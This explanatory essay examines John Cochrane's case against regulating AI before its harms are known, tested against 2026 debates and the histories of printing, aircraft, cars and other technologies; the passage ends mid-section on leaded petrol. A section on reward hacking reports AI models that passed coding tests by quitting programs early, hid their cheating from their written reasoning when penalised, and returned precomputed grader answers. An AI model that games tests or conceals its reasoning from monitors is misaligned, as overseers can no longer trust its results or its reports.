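# John Cochrane's argument that AI's consequences cannot be foreseen, and what it implies for regulation

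## Cochrane's argument and what prompted it

John Cochrane is an economist at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. He works mainly on finance and monetary policy and writes a blog, The Grumpy Economist. Since 2024 he has argued that governments should not write special rules for artificial intelligence (AI) until people have some experience of the harm it does. He bases this on the claims that nobody has ever foreseen what a major technology would do to society and politics, and that government regulates badly in general and worse when it knows little.

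Cochrane opposes preemptive regulation, meaning rules that a government makes for a technology before anyone has observed the harms they address. He objects to the timing of such rules, and does not oppose safety rules for cars or aircraft. People who favour preemptive rules usually rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a plausible risk of serious harm justifies restrictions before anyone has proved the harm. The principle is most persuasive for irreversible harm, which nobody can undo or compensate for once it is discovered. Cochrane instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule. They should first show a market failure, which is a case where voluntary exchange leaves people worse off than they could be, for example because it harms bystanders.

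### The 2024 essay

Cochrane made this argument in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax", one of twelve essays in a collection that Stanford launched in September 2024. The collection was modeled on the Federalist Papers, the essays written to win support for the US Constitution. According to Stanford HAI's *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), the editors asked contributors what AI had changed for democratic institutions and what strategy they would follow in response. Several contributors made proposals such as digital citizens' assemblies or a more capable civil service. Cochrane answered that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy."

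Cochrane had current policy in mind. The Washington Post opinion column *Regulators reflexively try to strangle disruptive tech. Now it’s AI’s turn* (2024) used his essay to criticize the Biden administration's executive order on AI and Vice President Harris, who had described AI-made misinformation as an existential threat to democracy. The columnist quotes Cochrane's objection to safety measures imposed "before we even know what AI can do, and before dangers reveal themselves."

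Cochrane also cited a passage by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and now a Nobel laureate, as an example of the thinking he opposes. Acemoglu writes that social and economic relations are very complex, and that when something disrupts them "all kinds of unforeseen consequences can follow". He says people urgently need to pay more attention to what the next wave of innovation could do to democratic and civic institutions, and warns that leaving that job to technology entrepreneurs risks "more destruction than we bargained for".

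Cochrane's reply comes in the essay's conclusion, which a somewhat more worried Hoover colleague reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*. He accepts Acemoglu's premise but draws the opposite conclusion, that if nobody can foresee the consequences, the political and regulatory state is "incapable of doing anything about it". The implied reasoning is that a rule forbids or requires an act because of what the act leads to, so whoever writes the rule has to know which acts lead where. Acemoglu denies that anyone knows this, yet he asks for a "proper balance" between innovation and democratic input, which would require estimates that, on his own account, nobody can make. In *Cochrane’s Law*, a commentary on the essay, Sooran sums this up as "We must predict the thing we cannot predict" and calls it a non-sequitur.

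The charge is fair if Acemoglu wants officials to forecast AI's effects and legislate against them, but not if he wants them to prepare without a forecast, as a hospital does when it keeps spare beds for emergencies it can't predict. Cochrane himself wants similar preparation, since he would strengthen civil society, the media and academia so that they can "detect and remedy problems as they occur". The two economists therefore disagree less about foresight than about who should have power over the technology while its effects are still unknown. Cochrane asks who the "we" in Acemoglu's sentences is, and suspects that it means officials overriding property rights.

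Cochrane's essay also closes with the words "Relax. It's going to be great", a prediction with no obvious justification if nobody can foresee AI's consequences. His best support for it is that past technologies disrupted a great deal but left people better off, so AI probably will too. That is a respectable argument, but it is still a forecast, and its strength depends on how closely AI resembles those earlier technologies.

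### The premises

Apart from its examples, the essay consists of four premises and a conclusion. The note after each premise shows whether the premise is about what people can know or how governments behave.

1. Nobody has foreseen the social and political effects of a major technology. (Knowledge.)
2. People have corrected the harms of new technologies as those harms appeared, and they had time to do so. (Mostly knowledge: it is a claim about when people learn.)
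3. Early rules are costly, because regulators lack information and because industries capture them. (Knowledge in the first half, government in the second.)
4. AI will follow the same path. (Knowledge.)

Therefore governments should wait for experience before they write rules for AI.

Cochrane writes that "nobody has ever foreseen the outcome" of technologies from movable type to Twitter. Even in hindsight, people still disagree about whether the industrial revolution advanced or hindered democracy. On correcting mistakes, he writes that there has "always been time to learn", and he doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for a modern Boeing without killing air travel. His low opinion of early rules comes from public choice economics, which treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. He draws on its idea of regulatory capture, in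 which an industry comes to use its regulator for its own benefit, often against newcomers. He adds that planners never have the information that prices convey.

Cochrane's conclusion depends on his premises about both knowledge and government. If he were right about knowledge, but governments were honest and quick to learn, they could write cautious, provisional rules and drop the ones that turned out badly. Ignorance alone would not make that worse than doing nothing. If he were right about government but wrong about knowledge, the risk of capture would be a reason to regulate little at any date, but not a reason to wait, since an industry can capture a regulator after ten years of experience as easily as before. Waiting makes sense when the two problems combine, because officials who know little write poor rules, and the firms that profit from those rules then keep them in force.

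Cochrane also shifts between two kinds of consequence. The effects he says nobody foresaw are social and political, while the harms he says people corrected in time are largely physical dangers, from industrial looms to aircraft. An engineer in 1910 could not have predicted how aviation would change war or cities, but knew that aircraft crash. Being unable to predict a technology's social effects does not settle whether anyone could have written a useful safety rule early on.

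Sooran condenses the essay into the law that governments should not regulate a technology until they have enough experience to understand its "full impact". Given what Cochrane says about the industrial revolution, governments would still not meet that test for the steam engine. Cochrane's own standard, "a concrete understanding of the problems", is lower and more workable.

Cochrane also observes in the essay that people will happily debate the dangers of AI when asked about them, but that when the question is about dangers to society, war, pandemics and political breakdown rank well ahead of AI. This bears on how much effort AI deserves but has little to do with when to regulate it.

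Instead of early rules, Cochrane wants competition and the ordinary rule of law, "a government of rights, not of permissions". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, develops the legal side of a similar position. It argues that the common law, which judges build up case by case, already has general tools that can govern new technologies, while special statutes entrench incumbents and suppress experiments. On this view, AI is subject to the law even without early rules, because a person injured by a product can still go to court, though only after the injury.

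### "We Must Act Now"

The dispute resumed on 13 July 2026, when the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a statement a few lines long titled "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and had co-chaired *The Digitalist Papers*. The statement opens, "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and in far less time, and it lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI, and to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements humans and benefits society.

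The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced that more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed the statement by the day of its release. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at nearly 2,000 two days later. The signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson, a Hoover colleague of Cochrane's, on the right. Vague wording made that breadth possible. The statement contains no licence, ban or other specific rule, so a signatory could have had almost any policy in mind, even just more research. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, declined to sign and invoked the "politician's fallacy": something must be done, this is something, therefore it must be done.

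Cochrane wrote on X, "You must be kidding." He said the signatories wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that no one had steered the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. He blamed "preemptive dirigisme", state direction of the economy in advance, for killing technology in Europe.

Acemoglu, who had signed the statement, defended it on X with a different argument from the one Cochrane had attacked in 2024. He wrote that good AI needs to complement people, and he described the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence as a thinly disguised "agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". This argument relies on a foreseen consequence. If developers are openly trying to build systems that can do people's jobs, a government does not need unusual foresight to expect some displacement, and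 the charge of contradiction no longer holds. But Acemoglu's argument now depends on a forecast that could be wrong. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that he thinks 10 percent job displacement within a decade is likely.

Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, asked how Acemoglu could sign when his best-known view on AI is that it does not amount to much. The two positions are compatible, since a technology can replace workers without making production much cheaper. By August Acemoglu was telling Fortune (2026) that frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) were making genuine advances, but that he still would not go along with "some inchoate belief that everything will work out fine."

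Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia at the AI developer Anthropic, challenged the premise about time. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, he says that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." If he is right about the speed, Cochrane could be wrong about AI even if his argument holds for every past technology.

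### The market-failure test

Cochrane gave the fullest version of his 2026 position on a podcast with Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recorded the week after the statement. One reason he expects AI to follow the old path is that long-run growth in the United States has stayed near 2 percent a year, at times reaching 3.5, and even the biggest inventions never pushed it to 10 or 15. Change at the usual pace leaves time to react. He also sees no sign yet of the upheaval the signatories fear, with unemployment at 4.1 percent. When Bourne mentions research that found an apparent decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, Cochrane answers that graduate hiring rises and falls. He may be right, but any policy of waiting is difficult because somebody has to decide when weak evidence has become strong enough to count as experience,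 and Cochrane offers no threshold.

Cochrane argues that anyone who proposes a regulation should document a market failure, show how the regulation would fix it, and consider how regulation tends to fail and how theirs would avoid those failures. He complains that the signatories name no market failure at all. His commentary "The Open Letter to Steer AI" makes the same demand. According to the summary in the Hoover Institution's *James Madison's Guide to the Problem of Power* (2026), the burden should stay on advocates to identify the specific failure and show that public institutions can correct it.

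This test differs from waiting for harm, though Cochrane tends to treat them together. An economist can often identify a market failure from the structure of a transaction before anyone gets hurt. If a developer sells access to a model and a customer uses it to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital bears a loss that neither the developer nor the customer had to pay for, which is a textbook externality. Job losses are harder to classify as market failures. When a cheaper method puts a weaver out of work, the loss reaches the weaver through prices and wages, and economists do not normally count that as a market failure unless something else has already distorted the market. The test is therefore more awkward for the signatories, who put jobs first, than for people who worry about safety.

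Mani Basharzad treats the two standards as one in FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), which cites Cochrane. He asks where the market failure is, but then concludes that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm, which is a far stricter standard.

Bourne also raised pre-release approval, which would require developers to get a regulator's consent before releasing a model. He said at least two signatories support this kind of rule. Cochrane's main objection is that the regulator would become a censor. He also suspects the AI companies' motives, because a firm that has spent $100 billion on a model has a strong incentive to welcome rules that keep out competitors.

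Cochrane distrusts optimistic forecasts about AI as well as pessimistic ones, so his position is more than a dislike of regulation justified with history. On the podcast he argues against cutting interest rates in anticipation of an AI productivity boom, and against counting on AI to repair the federal budget. In a June commentary that appears in the Hoover Institution's *Kevin Warsh's Fed Faces Forecasting Funk* (2026), he had raised the similar problem of how the central bank should make policy when forecasts and models remain deeply uncertain.

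### Which technologies he names

Cochrane applies his historical claim to many inventions. The 2024 essay cites movable type, the steam engine, the factory, the airliner, birth control, the mainframe computer and social media. He uses industrial looms, cars, aircraft and nuclear power as examples of people dealing with dangers as they emerged, but he also uses nuclear power as an example of the opposite, a technology that he says fearful regulators ruined. In May 2026 he added the steamship and the telegraph, according to the Hoover Institution's *Niall Ferguson on the Endless Almost-Deal in Iran* (2026), and on the podcast he added the tractor and the truck.

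People who retell the argument often add radio and electricity as examples of inventions whose effects nobody foresaw. Cochrane's essay doesn't use radio that way. It mentions radio as one of the industries that captured their regulators, and shortwave radio as a way to get around censors. Korinek, on the other side of the July exchange, gave electricity as one example of a change slow enough for people to adapt to.

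## Were the effects of past technologies foreseen?

Cochrane's premise that nobody has foreseen the effects of a major technology covers several kinds of foresight, some much easier than others. A person looking at a new invention might try to work out:

1. what the device will do, such as how fast it will run and what it will cost;
2. who will use it, and for what;
3. its direct hazards, meaning the ways it can injure people or help some people injure others;
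4. its long-run effects on society and politics.

The speed of cars and the risk of collisions followed from the machine itself, but mass ownership, the suburbs and the politics of oil depended on what millions of people chose to do with cars.

Cochrane's claim is strongest for long-run effects, which his wording emphasises. In the passage Sooran reproduces, he writes that nobody foresaw the outcome, "and especially the social and political consequences of new technology". Others outside his camp agree. ACOLA (2018), Australia's council of learned academies, published the statement that no one has ever succeeded in predicting where technology will lead, or who will win and lose from it. Even Korinek, who helped to organise "We Must Act Now", says "we are driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

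Safety rules, though, mostly concern direct hazards. A government can require brakes on cars without foreseeing that cars will lead to the growth of suburbs. People have sometimes foreseen particular dangers, as some public health scientists did with leaded petrol in the 1920s.

Cochrane's claim that "nobody has ever" foreseen a technology's effects is too strong even for long-run effects, and one of his own examples contradicts it. He writes that China's emperors banned ocean voyages in 1430 after "foreseeing social and political change", because they expected merchants to threaten their power. He tells the story to show how much harm a ban can do, but he also treats the emperors as roughly right about the merchants, whose rise he calls a step toward democracy.

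### Printing

Cochrane's fullest historical case is the printing press. In a passage in Managerial Econ's *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024), he calls Luther "the social influencer of his age", who wrote many pamphlets that the Catholic Church regarded as misinformation. The Reformation led to a century of disastrous warfare, which Cochrane says nobody foresaw because people at the time were more concerned with salvation. The press also made possible the scientific journal, the Enlightenment and arguably democracy. He asks whether more censorship would have been good.

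German church records from the 1480s, a generation before Luther, support Cochrane on several points. Some of the printing press's best customers did not yet understand what it did. According to Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, proofreaders in Regensburg checked every copy of a new mass book in 1485 and thanked God for the miracle that they were all identical. Two years later in Freising, several people checked every copy of a printed prayer book, apparently without realising that one copy would have been enough.

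Church leaders also misjudged where printing would lead. Kawohl argues that Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg and one of the ablest church administrators in Germany, brought in printers in 1479 mainly because he wanted correct and uniform prayer books throughout his diocese. Some forty years later, printing helped to split the church.

Contemporaries were better at foreseeing hazards. On 22 March 1485 Berthold of Henneberg, the archbishop of Mainz, banned translating any work into German, or selling such a translation, without the approval of university examiners. Offenders faced excommunication, confiscation and fines. He also asked Frankfurt's city council to appoint "one or two doctors" to inspect every book at its fair. Henneberg argued that German was too poor to convey the meaning of scripture, and that "ignorant and unlearned men and women" could not work out the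 true sense for themselves.

His stated worry was corrupted scripture, but the church also feared heretical ideas and laymen who might think themselves cleverer than their priests, according to the University Library of Bern's *Media change*. In November 1487 Pope Innocent VIII issued the first papal bull on printing, which History of Information describes as directed against the printers of condemned books. Alexander VI's bull of 1501 confirmed that printers needed church approval and limited the censors to matters contrary to the faith.

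The archbishop had identified something important, since ordinary people reading scripture in their own language, and judging it without a priest, became central to the Reformation 32 years later. But he gave no hint of religious war, although there were precedents nearby. Followers of the executed reformer Jan Hus had fought wars in Bohemia in the 1420s. In 1476 a shepherd named Hans Böhm, who preached against the clergy and taxes, reportedly drew crowds of up to 40,000 near Würzburg before the authorities burned him at the stake. Rudolf, who later had Henneberg's edict printed, was prince-bishop at the time.

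This case is limited evidence against Cochrane for two reasons. Printers had been selling German Bibles since the 1460s, so Henneberg was reacting partly to what he had already seen. He also regarded lay reading as a danger, while Cochrane and most modern readers regard it as one of the great benefits of printing. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology* distinguishes consequences that people fail to anticipate from those they do not want. Henneberg anticipated lay reading but did not want it. An official who correctly predicts what a technology will do can still be wrong to prevent it.

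### The internet

The internet offers a better test, because researchers have collected many predictions made while it was new. Elon University keeps a database of predictions from 1990 to 1995, which it built with the Pew Internet project. In *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), Book and Frontani analysed 244 predictions reported in the press between 1993, when the first easy-to-use web browser appeared, and 1995. They drew mainly on The New York Times and Wired, but also used other newspapers and magazines and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. They sorted the predictions by discipline and author and grouped them under nine themes, such as the economy, schools, and security and privacy.

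They took the method from Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist who had studied early predictions about the telephone. Pool found that some of those forecasts were good and others bad, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody ever foresees a technology's effects. The best forecasts came from people who considered the market and the engineering together.

Many of the predictions of hazards in the Elon database were good. Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, warned in 1995 that viruses would become an extraordinarily serious problem once most personal computers were on networks. He said a criminal with a gun might attack one person, but with a network "I can attack a million people at a time". The security researchers Steven Bellovin and William Cheswick saw in 1994 that portable computers would strain defences designed for machines in an office.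 Howard Rheingold warned in 1993 that swindlers would exploit the distance between a person and an online identity. In 1995 the writer Justin Hall wrote of advertisers, "They will know us, and they will manipulate us", and expected people to get more personalised mail from products than from other people.

Predictions about society and politics have a weaker record. Commentators in the database mostly expected larger social networks to increase trust and the internet to increase civic involvement, though many had doubts. Few people looking at politics since then would say that trust has grown. Robert Kraut, who studied how 50 families used the internet, saw signs in 1995 that it was making people more parochial but also widening their interests, and said he did not know which effect would dominate.

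A famous failed forecast came from Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker. In a February 1995 Newsweek article, preserved by Elon University, he wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and that no computer network would change the way government works. He also dismissed the idea that commerce would move from offices and malls to networks. Stoll was badly wrong about how people would use the internet, but he also rejected the popular belief that digital networks would make government more democratic, and on that point he was closer to right than the enthusiasts.

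### Nuclear weapons

The clearest counterexample to Cochrane is a political forecast about nuclear weapons. On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory completed a memorandum for the US government, known as the Franck Report after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They argued that the United States could not prevent an arms race by keeping the science secret or buying up the world's uranium, because other countries knew the basic physics and had access to ore. They predicted that the race would start in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

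Franck and his colleagues therefore predicted a major political effect, roughly to the year, and gave the right reasons. They were less accurate about what the race would lead to. They imagined surprise attacks on American cities and doubted that the threat of retaliation would give much protection, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Cochrane could fairly answer that the bomb was an unusually easy case to predict, because it had one obvious use and only governments could afford to build it. The committee had to predict how a few rival states would respond to a threat, and there were many past examples to draw on. Anyone predicting the effects of the printing press or the internet would have had to consider many more decisions.

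### Choosing among forecasts

A better objection is that historians can pick out correct forecasts only afterwards. Among 244 published predictions, some were bound to come true. A reader in 1995 had no reliable way to rank the forecasts of Schmidt, Stoll and Negroponte. Expertise did not help much. Book and Frontani cite research in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed. The US government faced the same problem in 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb.

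Some hazard forecasts have been false alarms. Cochrane cites the fear that genetically modified crops would cause uncontrollable biological problems. That fear led Europe to restrict the crops, although he says there was no scientific evidence of harm. A tally that counts Schmidt's warning as a success should also include failures like this one.

This objection is sound, but it replaces Cochrane's premise that nobody foresaw the effects with the premise that nobody could tell whom to believe. The new premise is more plausible but less absolute, because people can sometimes check the reasoning behind a forecast before its outcome is known. Groves's estimate relied on the Soviet Union being short of ore and industrial skill, which was hard to verify. The Franck committee relied on physics that scientists everywhere already knew. Schmidt had to assume only that some programmers are criminals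 and that a network lets a program reach many machines. According to the Elon researchers, the people who discounted the risk of network attacks tended to be campaigning against government regulation of encryption. This suggests that the disagreement was more political than technical.

### Reward hacking

AI safety researchers have made at least one forecast of this checkable kind. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described reward hacking, in which a system earns its score without doing the task. Developers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the number. If the reward imperfectly measures what the developer wants, and a shortcut raises it more easily than doing the task, the system will tend to learn the shortcut. Their example was a cleaning robot that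 is rewarded when it sees no mess and so learns to shut its eyes.

As evidence, they cited an earlier experiment in which an automated search for a circuit that could keep time had instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They predicted that the same thing would happen in more capable systems, where it would matter more.

AI models have learned to cheat on their tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training on programming tasks had learned to pass tests by making programs quit before the tests ran. When the researchers penalised the model for openly planning to cheat, it kept cheating but stopped revealing the plan in its written reasoning. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated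 in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. In one case, METR asked o3 to write a faster program, and it instead found the answer the grading software had already computed and returned it. On a broader set of software tasks, METR caught o3 cheating in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, so how often a model cheats depends heavily on the task.

Selecting successful predictions in hindsight is less of a concern here, because Amodei and colleagues named only five problems and explained how each would arise. But they described a technical failure without saying when it would become common or how much damage it would do outside tests. They also wrote mainly about single systems, not teams of AI agents.

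AI researchers have a much worse record on jobs. Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Hiring and pay for radiologists then boomed, as Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion. Smith argues that inventors cannot know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or make them more useful, and that the more general its uses, the less they know. In 1765, James Watt could not have listed most of the uses of steam power, let alone said whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith thinks economists do no better, and cites Acemoglu's work on robots, which he says many later studies contradicted.

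The two forecasts from 2016 required different knowledge. Reward hacking follows from how developers train AI systems, which Amodei and colleagues understood well. The demand for radiologists also depends on how many scans doctors order, what else radiologists do and who is legally liable for a diagnosis, and Hinton had no special knowledge of any of that. Smith himself separates the two subjects. He opposes steering AI for the sake of jobs but calls AI "a very severe security threat" and wants governments to act on it.

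### Cochrane's own forecast about jobs

Cochrane makes predictions too, and the most specific is about employment. "Some people will lose their jobs. More people will get new jobs," he said on the Cato Institute podcast. He pointed out that monks found other work after Gutenberg, as wagon drivers did after the steam engine and farmers after the tractor. (He put 70 percent of Americans on farms in 1900. The usual figure is nearer 40 percent of workers, which does not affect his point.)

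He also explained why he expects this to happen again. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, so a worker who hands some of them to a machine can do more of the others. Cheaper production lets firms sell more, and they may need as many workers as before to do it. AI could also make small companies easier to start by taking over their legal and personnel work. His main example is the British textile industry of the early 1800s, where skilled weavers lost wages to automated looms while total employment in textiles grew dramatically.

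Cochrane says that nobody can know what AI will do, but he also says that it will create more jobs than it destroys. Critics can reasonably ask how he knows. He answers that historical precedents are the one useful thing economists have here, and he mentions "the last 500 technical innovations". He is relying on a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones, and Cochrane can likewise expect new jobs without being able to name them. This removes the contradiction if AI belongs in the same group as the tractor and the loom, which Acemoglu and Korinek both doubt.

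*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of payroll records for millions of American workers, is the best-known evidence against Cochrane's argument. Its August update, with data through June, found no economy-wide job displacement, which is what Cochrane would predict. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

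*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a companion article by the three economists, reports that the gap was 15 percent a year earlier by the same measure. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of young workers had fallen about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown about 10 percent in the others. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment declined mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers.

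Cochrane spoke before this revision came out, but payroll data on this scale was already more than the "anecdotal evidence" he called it on the podcast. He suggested that many graduates had chosen degrees that prepared them badly for work. The economists give that idea some support, since the gap shrinks when they account for education. They add that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used, that their estimates are larger than those from national surveys, and that they cannot say how much of the divergence AI caused. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. But Smith says most studies find little effect, and cites one in which firms that adopted AI hired more than others in their industry.

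Cochrane's forecast is about total employment in the long run, so none of this refutes it. The forecast can be right even if some young people cannot find a first job in 2026, just as it is consistent with what happened to the weavers. That makes it easier to defend but less useful to a government deciding whether to help people in the meantime, because the base rate is little help in predicting who will lose out or for how long. Economic historians still disagree about how many decades it took for British workers' wages to catch up with the growth in output.

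The appeal to base rates also supports the case for early safety rules. Cochrane uses the history of technology to expect new jobs that he cannot describe. A regulator can use the same history to expect accidents that nobody has described yet, since boilers, cars and aircraft all killed people before engineers made them reasonably safe. Cochrane himself writes, in the conclusion that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, "Of course AI is not perfectly safe."

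## What happened when rules came early or late

Cochrane also claims that people corrected the harms of past technologies in time, and that early rules do lasting damage. The histories of six technologies can help test both claims. Governments let aircraft, cars and leaded petrol spread before seriously regulating them. Rules for nuclear power, genetically modified crops and recombinant DNA came before wide use.

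| Technology | First use | Early warning | First rules | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | 1903 | Passenger death, 1908 | Connecticut 1911, federal 1926 | Very safe after decades of crashes |
| Cars (Britain) | 1890s | Pedestrian death, 1896 | Speed limit, 1896 | No limit from 1931, new limit in towns in 1935 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | Scientists' objections, 1922 | Federal cuts, 1973 | Ban for road vehicles, 1996 |
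| Nuclear power (US) | 1957 | Known from the 1940s | Licensing, 1954 | No new orders for about 30 years after 1978 |
| Modified crops (Europe) | 1990s | 1980s | Approval rules, 1990 | Farmers grow very little |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | Early 1970s | 1973 | Pause 1974, guidelines 1976 | Looser rules from late 1978 |

### Aircraft

Aviation is Cochrane's best case. Congress passed no general safety law until the Air Commerce Act of 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and flying still became extraordinarily safe. According to MIT News, airline passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Much of that improvement came from studying crashes. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* calls it delusional to imagine that the industry could have produced the present system fully formed.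 As Cochrane put it on the Cato Institute podcast, nobody needed a regulator to "tell Orville Wright which way to put the flaps". (Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has nevertheless proposed regulating AI like aircraft.)

But established operators wanted rules well before 1926, and Congress did not spend those 23 years patiently learning. TIME reported the operators' trade association's figures for 1922, when about 1,200 civilian aircraft were flying in the United States. Established companies, which had inspections and experienced pilots, ran half of the aircraft and had 12 accidents. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought surplus government planes for a few hundred dollars and picked up passengers wherever they could, had 122. The association stood to gain from a law that grounded cheap rivals, and its figures omit how many hours each group flew. Still, the established companies are unlikely to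 have flown only a tenth as much as the gypsy pilots.

Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* blames the failure of earlier aviation bills on "indifference, ego, suspicion, and ineptness". Congressional committees guarded their jurisdiction, and defenders of states' rights feared federal control. USPS's *Coming in on a wing and a prayer* counts 34 pilots who died while the Post Office ran its own airmail routes, from 1918 to 1926. Pilot licences would not have saved all of them, since storms and primitive navigation were also to blame.

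Connecticut came close to testing Cochrane's question about a 1910 safety regulator. In June 1911 it passed a law on registering aircraft and licensing pilots, which DeLuca, in *Airborne Pioneers*, calls the world's first aviation law. Other states copied it. The law did not drive aviation out of Connecticut, where the engine maker Pratt & Whitney set up in 1925 and became one of the state's largest employers. It may not have saved many lives either, given TIME's complaint that no state or federal law gave air passengers the safeguards they had on other transport.

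The first federal rules, issued on the last day of 1926, were also modest. They required licences for aircraft, pilots and mechanics in interstate commerce, and people who applied on time could keep flying for some months while officials considered their applications, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. The government also built light and radio beacons to guide pilots. An expert committee had advised Congress that perfection "cannot and will not be achieved" in a first law. The regulators of 1926 started with licences and inspections, and their successors added more rules as they learned from crashes, whereas Cochrane assumes in his question that an early regulator must write the whole rule book at once.

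### British cars

In *The red flag (not that one)*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2026), uses the history of British roads to argue for controls on AI. He is answering the investor Marc Andreessen, who compares resistance to AI with the "red flag" laws that once made a man walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles. Parliament wrote those laws in the 1860s for steam traction engines, which frightened horses. It repealed them in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars, so the laws held up very few motorists, although they may have discouraged inventors.

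A speed limit of 14 mph replaced them. Parliament raised it to 20 mph in 1903, but drivers ignored it. From 1931 private cars had no speed limit at all, and the law relied instead on a new offence of reckless driving. According to *To the Limit*, a history of British speed limits, the transport minister Herbert Morrison argued that the police should prosecute people who drove dangerously rather than people who exceeded an arbitrary number. This is close to the common-law approach of *Law Proofing the Future*.

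John Q describes the result as a failed experiment in "motoring anarchy". In 1934, when barely a tenth of households owned a car, cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. Parliament then imposed a 30 mph limit in towns.

According to a transport minister's answer in Hansard (1934), the record of Parliament, road deaths fell from 7,305 in 1930, the last year of the old speed limit, to 6,691 in 1931, the first year without it. Deaths later rose to a record 7,343 in 1934, according to Grace's Guide's *Leslie Hore-Belisha*, but that was only 38 more than in 1930. Scrapping a limit that drivers ignored seems to have made little difference to the number of deaths.

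The 1935 limit, which the police did enforce, probably made more difference. Deaths in town police districts fell from 3,392 in the year before it to 2,761 in the year after, according to Hansard (1936). The government had introduced pedestrian crossings at about the same time, and one MP suggested that they deserved some of the credit (Hansard, 1935). The minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, said he would share the credit "in any way provided we achieve the results".

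An experimental 30 mph limit in Oxford showed why the general standard was not enough. In under five months the police prosecuted 164 people for exceeding the limit, but only two of them for reckless driving as well. One MP concluded that the other 162 had endangered nobody. Oliver Stanley, then transport minister, replied that a driver doing 30 had a chance of saving a child who ran into the road, while at 50 or 60 the child would die however well the motorist drove. A court judging one driver's conduct after a crash was poorly suited to setting a safe speed for a whole town.

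Britain did learn eventually. Fewer than 2,000 people now die on its roads each year, and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by about 99 percent. But it could have learned some of the lessons much earlier. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* uses cars to argue that rules normally follow popular use. It points out that many people knew drunk drivers were dangerous before 1925, when Parliament extended to cars the drink laws it had made for steam engines. That example also supports the case for earlier rules, because the danger was clear without thirty years of motoring.

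If the measures of 1935 explain the fall in town deaths, each year of delay led to around 600 deaths. Cochrane's statement that there has "always been time to learn" is true of Britain as a country, but not of the people who died during the delay. Most of the people killed by cars were not travelling in one, whereas airmail pilots at least knew the risk they were taking.

### Leaded petrol

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. Public health scientists had objected in 1922, because doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the Surgeon General studied about 250 men, mostly drivers and garage workers.

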